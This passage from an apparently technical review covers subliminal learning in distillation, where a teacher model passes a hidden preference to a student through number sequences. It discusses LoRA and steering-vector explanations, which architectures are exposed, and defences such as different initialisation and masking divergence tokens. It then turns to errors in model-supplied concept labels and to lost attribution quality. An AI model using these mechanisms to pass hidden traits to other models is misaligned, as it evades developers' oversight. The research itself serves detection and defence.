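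### How far this applies to language models

In the language-model version, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B. The original model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from the cat-loving teacher.

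Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on to them. They found that the transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The transfer also depended on the system prompt. With one size of add-on, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but only to 12.9% when it used none.

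Their result is reassuring about full fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain the digit experiment, which uses no add-on. The mechanism in the digit network may differ from the one in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the language-model case by a single direction added to the model's internal values. When the same researchers let the small digit network change only its biases, which can add such a direction, accuracy stayed near chance.

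### Which two-branch designs are exposed

Two heads on one backbone share its parameters, which more than meets the condition of a shared starting point. The opaque head's gradient changes the backbone directly, so a trait can carry over without imitation. This applies to A2R's shared recurrent network and to concept models with a jointly trained side-channel, unless a stop-gradient protects the shared layers. CODI also meets the shared-start condition, because the same weights serve as both teacher and student.

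A separate student meets the shared-initialization condition if it starts from the teacher's parameters or from the same base model. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start students from the teacher because doing so improves distillation. Frosst and Hinton's tree doesn't meet the condition because its architecture differs from its teacher's. It can still learn the teacher's errors from the class probabilities, but not through shared initialization.

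The most informative test is to train a second student from a teacher that lacks the suspected trait, as Li and colleagues did for their control. Developers who don't suspect a particular trait can instead train another student from different initial parameters and check whether the two students behave differently on unrelated inputs. Using different initial parameters is also the simplest defence against inherited traits, though it may make distillation less effective.

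Two other defences require knowing which trait to look for. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and that leaving these out of the loss mostly stops it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens per sequence account for about 70% of the difference in probability between biased and neutral prompts. Finding such tokens requires a comparison with a model that lacks the trait. The other defence, removing the aligned part of the gradient, requires examples of the trait. Liminal training, which keeps the student close to its starting point early on, needs no such examples, but in Kitkana and Arora's experiment it only reduced accuracy on digits from 55.3% to 49.0%.

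### When a model supplies the concept labels

Expert labels are expensive, so developers increasingly use a model that handles images and text to label the concepts. If that model's labels are wrong, the concept predictor learns the errors but can still have high accuracy on held-out labels from the same source.

These errors can be very basic. In a redness test by Barbiero and colleagues, three models misranked increasingly red copies of a digit. For CLIP, they measured how closely its representation of each image matched its representation of the word "red". They asked the other two, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies was redder, and took the majority of three answers. The result could still depend on which copy was on the left, because repeating a question doesn't remove an error that isn't random.

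The test works for any concept that developers can vary in a known direction. Making an image redder, for example, should always raise its redness score, but the absolute score doesn't matter because redness could be measured on any scale. Swapping the order of the images is an even easier check because it needs no correct labels.

Moondream2 made the most mistakes, but its order became perfect without any training when Barbiero and colleagues ranked the images by comparing them with ordered examples. This was an easy case because a computer can produce any shade of red. For bone spurs, a radiologist would have to order real x-rays, which would bring back some of the expense that automatic labels were meant to avoid.

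### What distillation fails to carry over

A student model can inherit unwanted traits from its teacher and still lose useful ones. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled ResNet-152, a large image classifier, into the smaller ResNet-34. They made heatmaps of the pixels that most affected each prediction and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the object. The table gives their results for detailed heatmaps. "Mass" is the share of the whole heatmap that lies on the object, and "rank" is the same share for only the strongest pixels.

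| Temperature | Weight on the teacher | Accuracy | Mass | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | none | 73.3% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0% | 18.6% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6% | 16.1% | 15.9% |

Czufarow and Babin conclude that fine-grained attribution fell below the undistilled baseline in every setting. Mass did fall in all five, by between 8% and 20.5% in relative terms, but rank rose in two. The smallest drops in mass are also uncertain, because the undistilled ResNet-34 had a mass of 22.8% instead of 20.3% in another experiment in the same study, a larger difference than the drop in four of the five settings. The clearest result is that a very high weight on the teacher made everything worse.

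The effect also depends on the student. MobileNet lost more than a fifth of its mass with every teacher, while EfficientNet-B0 gained about a third. This gain contradicts the study's statement that convolutional students consistently got worse. A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, so these figures are indirect evidence about what a network uses. Still, they are a reason to check the features underlying a distilled concept model even when its accuracy hasn't changed.

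Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that, for distillation in general, matching a teacher's score doesn't show that the student has kept the abilities behind it. A student may have the same accuracy but worse calibration, or make more mistakes on a minority group. Wang cites a study that tested distilled code models by rewriting programs without changing what they do. The tests found differences between student and teacher in up to 62% of cases, which accuracy had missed.

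Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" with each student model, listing the abilities that matter for its intended use, how well the student kept them, and why any losses are acceptable. For an interpretable branch, the list should include calibration if users see the branch's probabilities. Wang acknowledges that the student should lose some of the teacher's behaviour, so the statement has to identify which differences are improvements.
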